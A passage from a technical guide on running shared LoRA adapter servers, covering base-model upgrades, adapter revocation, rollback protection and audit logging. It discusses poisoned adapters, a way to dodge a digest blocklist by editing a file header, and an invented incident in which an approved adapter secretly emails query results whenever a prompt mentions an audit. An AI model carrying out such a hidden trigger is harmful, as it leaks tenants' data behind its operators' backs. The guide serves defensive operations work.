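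Giving each version its own salt removes the need to pause or to clear the cache. PSRL's *KV Cache Management* describes a similar design, which tags cached entries with the model's version and skips the stale ones. The example in NVIDIA's *RL Implementation Guide* instead pauses in "keep" mode without clearing the cache, so a reply in progress continues from old keys and values. In some training runs, the extra speed can justify this.

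The load_inplace option is acceptable on a training server used by only one team, provided each version has its own salt. On a shared server, loading the update under a new digest achieves the same result without these problems.

### Upgrading the base model

When the operator adopts a new base model, every existing binding stops matching. Testers then retest each adapter on the new base model, including for hidden behaviour. In Lelle's experiments the same poisoned data produced different cues on different base models, so test results from the old base model are a poor guide to the new one. An adapter that passes keeps its files and digest, and the registry gives it a new version with a new binding. If an adapter fails, its author has to retrain it.

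Suppose an operator has 5,000 adapters and 20 servers, each with a copy of a 140 GB base model. Normal traffic needs 18 servers, and the other two are spares. During the upgrade, the servers with the old base model and those with the new one each need two spares, because a server with one model can't replace a server with the other. The operator therefore needs 22 servers for seven weeks.

| Week | Servers with old base | Servers with new base | Work |
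|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2 | Approve the new base model and test every adapter on it |
| 2–4 | 11 | 11 | Move adapters that passed; authors retrain the others |
| 5–7 | 4 | 18 | Test and move the retrained adapters |
| 8 | 0 | 20 | Withdraw adapters that nobody retrained |

At 500 test prompts per adapter, the first week's tests produce 2.5 million replies. Two servers that each finish ten replies per second need about 35 hours to generate them. Clients keep using the same aliases throughout.

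The two extra servers need 280 GB of GPU memory for their copies of the base weights. Putting both base models on every server would avoid the extra machines but take up far more memory. On a 320 GB server, adding the second model would reduce the space for adapters and stored keys and values from 180 GB to 40 GB.

Some adapter authors will have lost their training data or stopped answering, so tenants who use their adapters will have to choose between another adapter and the plain base model. When the old servers stop, the gateway should refuse requests for any adapter still bound to the old base model, even if its matrices would fit the new one. The operator should archive the old base model, since investigators may need it to reproduce an old reply.

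### Withdrawing an adapter

1. **Mark it revoked.** The operator changes the status of every registry record with the adapter's digest, including other tenants' records, and adds the digest to a list of forbidden digests.
2. **Stop new lookups.** Gateways drop any stored copy of the records. The operator also disables anything that could load the adapter again, such as a resolver's directory, a start-up list or a DynamoModel object.
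3. **Unload it from every server.** The gateway ends replies in progress, and the program that carries out tool calls refuses any more calls from this adapter.
4. **Delete local copies and caches.** This includes download directories and any external prefix cache. One sealed copy stays in quarantine for investigators.
5. **Confirm by digest.** A script hashes the adapter files on every server and checks each server's list of loaded adapters. It then requests the digest from each server directly and expects a "not found" error.

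The order matters because if someone unloads the adapter while its files are still in the resolver's directory, the resolver loads it again at the next request for that name.

In vLLM 0.22.0, unloading an adapter deletes its name from the web server's table but doesn't make the engine remove its weights. The weights probably stay in memory until other adapters replace them. Ordinary requests can't reach them without the name, but restarting the server is the only sure way to remove them. According to the documentation, an unload request can give the adapter's ID instead of its name, but the code rejects requests without a name.

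Dynamo keeps downloaded adapters in a local cache directory, which the operator also has to empty. Some installations use separate servers to process prompts and generate replies, and both kinds hold the adapter. NVIDIA notes that Dynamo's unloading has no end-to-end test for SGLang, which is another reason to restart.

### Revoking a signing identity

The operator revokes a single adapter by blocking its digest. Revoking a signing identity puts every adapter signed with it in doubt. Removing the identity from the gate's list stops new uploads signed with it, but adapters already in the registry keep running because the servers check only the operator's approval signature. The operator has to search the registry for adapters signed with that identity and decide what to do with each one.

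Suppose a thief copies a tenant's long-lived key on Wednesday, and the registry has 40 adapters signed with it. If the registry admitted 38 of them before Wednesday, the thief can't have signed those, and only the other two need urgent tests. The admission time is better evidence than the signer's date, which a thief can make up. If instead an intruder had been changing the tenant's training workflow since an unknown date, all 40 would need new tests.

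When an honest author has used a poisoned data set, searching the attestations for the data set's digest is more useful than revoking the author's identity. Revocation would stop good adapters and miss other authors' adapters trained on the same data.

### Preventing a return to a revoked version

A revoked adapter version still has a valid approval signature. An attacker who can edit the registry could restore the version's old record, and an administrator could do so by accident when loading a backup made before the revocation. The list of forbidden digests should therefore be kept in separate storage that allows additions but no deletions. The admission gate, the loading program and the gateway all check this list.

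The signed record for each alias also needs a number that rises with every change. The gateway saves the highest number it has accepted and rejects a record with a lower one. If the operator deliberately returns to version 3, the registry creates a new record with a higher number, so the gateway accepts the change.

An author can get a forbidden adapter past the forbidden list by changing a comment in the safetensors header, which gives the file a new digest but leaves the weights alone. A second digest, computed only from the matrices and the configuration values that affect them, would still match. Altering one weight slightly would change that digest too, so a new upload from the same source needs thorough tests.

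### What to log

| Field | For each request | For each load |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Start and end of the reply | Start and end of the load, and time of unloading |
| Tenant | Found from the credential | All tenants with an active record for the adapter |
| Alias | As the client sent it | All aliases that point to the adapter |
| Adapter digest | From the registry record | Computed from the files just before loading |
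| Base digest | From the chosen server's start-up check | From the same check |
| Server | The one that replied | The one that loaded the adapter |

Each request also needs an ID that the tenant receives with the reply. At about 300 bytes per log entry, a million requests a day produce 300 MB of logs, or 27 GB in 90 days. The logs should be stored where the model servers can't alter them. They don't need to contain prompts, which are often confidential.

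vLLM's own log isn't enough. In version 0.22.0, it records an adapter's name and path when someone loads it through the endpoint, and its name and the resolver's when a resolver does. It never includes a digest unless the operator uses digests as names. The integer ID is no substitute, because each web server process numbers adapters in the order they load and overwrites any ID that a resolver supplies.

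Newer versions of vLLM can return a weight-version label with each reply, showing which tokens were generated before and after a change of weights. vLLM doesn't check the label, and the whole engine has only one current label. The label could hold the base model's digest, but it can't distinguish between the adapters of several tenants.

### Approved on Monday, poisoned on Thursday

In this invented incident, version 4 of sql-lora passes the gate on Monday morning, and the registry moves tenant A's alias to it at 10:05. The operator also offers version 4 to tenant C under the alias query-helper. On Thursday at 14:20, a tester finds that version 4 emails query results to an unknown address whenever a prompt mentions an audit. The operator revokes the version at 14:25 and moves tenant A's alias back to version 3.

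| Time | Tenant | Alias | Adapter | Base | Server |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 10:04 | A | sql-lora | b7e0... | 4f1c... | 3 |
| Monday 10:06 | A | sql-lora | d83a... | 4f1c... | 3 |
| Tuesday 16:30 | C | query-helper | d83a... | 4f1c... | 7 |
| Thursday 14:24 | A | sql-lora | d83a... | 4f1c... | 7 |
| Thursday 14:27 | A | sql-lora | b7e0... | 4f1c... | 3 |

A search for d83a... returns 44,300 requests, of which 41,200 are from tenant A and 3,100 are from tenant C. A search for the alias sql-lora from Monday morning until the revocation would return 41,800. It would wrongly include 600 requests that used version 3 before the change and miss all the requests from tenant C.

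The load log shows that servers 3, 7 and 12 received the poisoned adapter. Server 12 has been offline for repairs since Tuesday, so the unload command didn't reach it and its disk still holds a copy. Without the log, the operator might have put the server back into service with that copy in place.

These logs show which requests used the adapter, but not which ones triggered the backdoor. The operator gives each tenant a list of its request IDs, and the tenants search their own prompts for mentions of an audit. The program that sends the emails may have a log of recipients, which would show directly what leaked. If nobody kept the prompts or the tool calls, both tenants have to treat all 44,300 requests as possible leaks.

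If the operator had used load_inplace and logged only aliases, the request log would show "sql-lora" all week. The registry would still show which version each server should have used, but neither record would show whether a server had missed the update or kept old cached blocks. Running the prompts again wouldn't establish which version was used either, because the same prompt can produce a different reply, and an email sent on Tuesday may depend on a database that has since changed.
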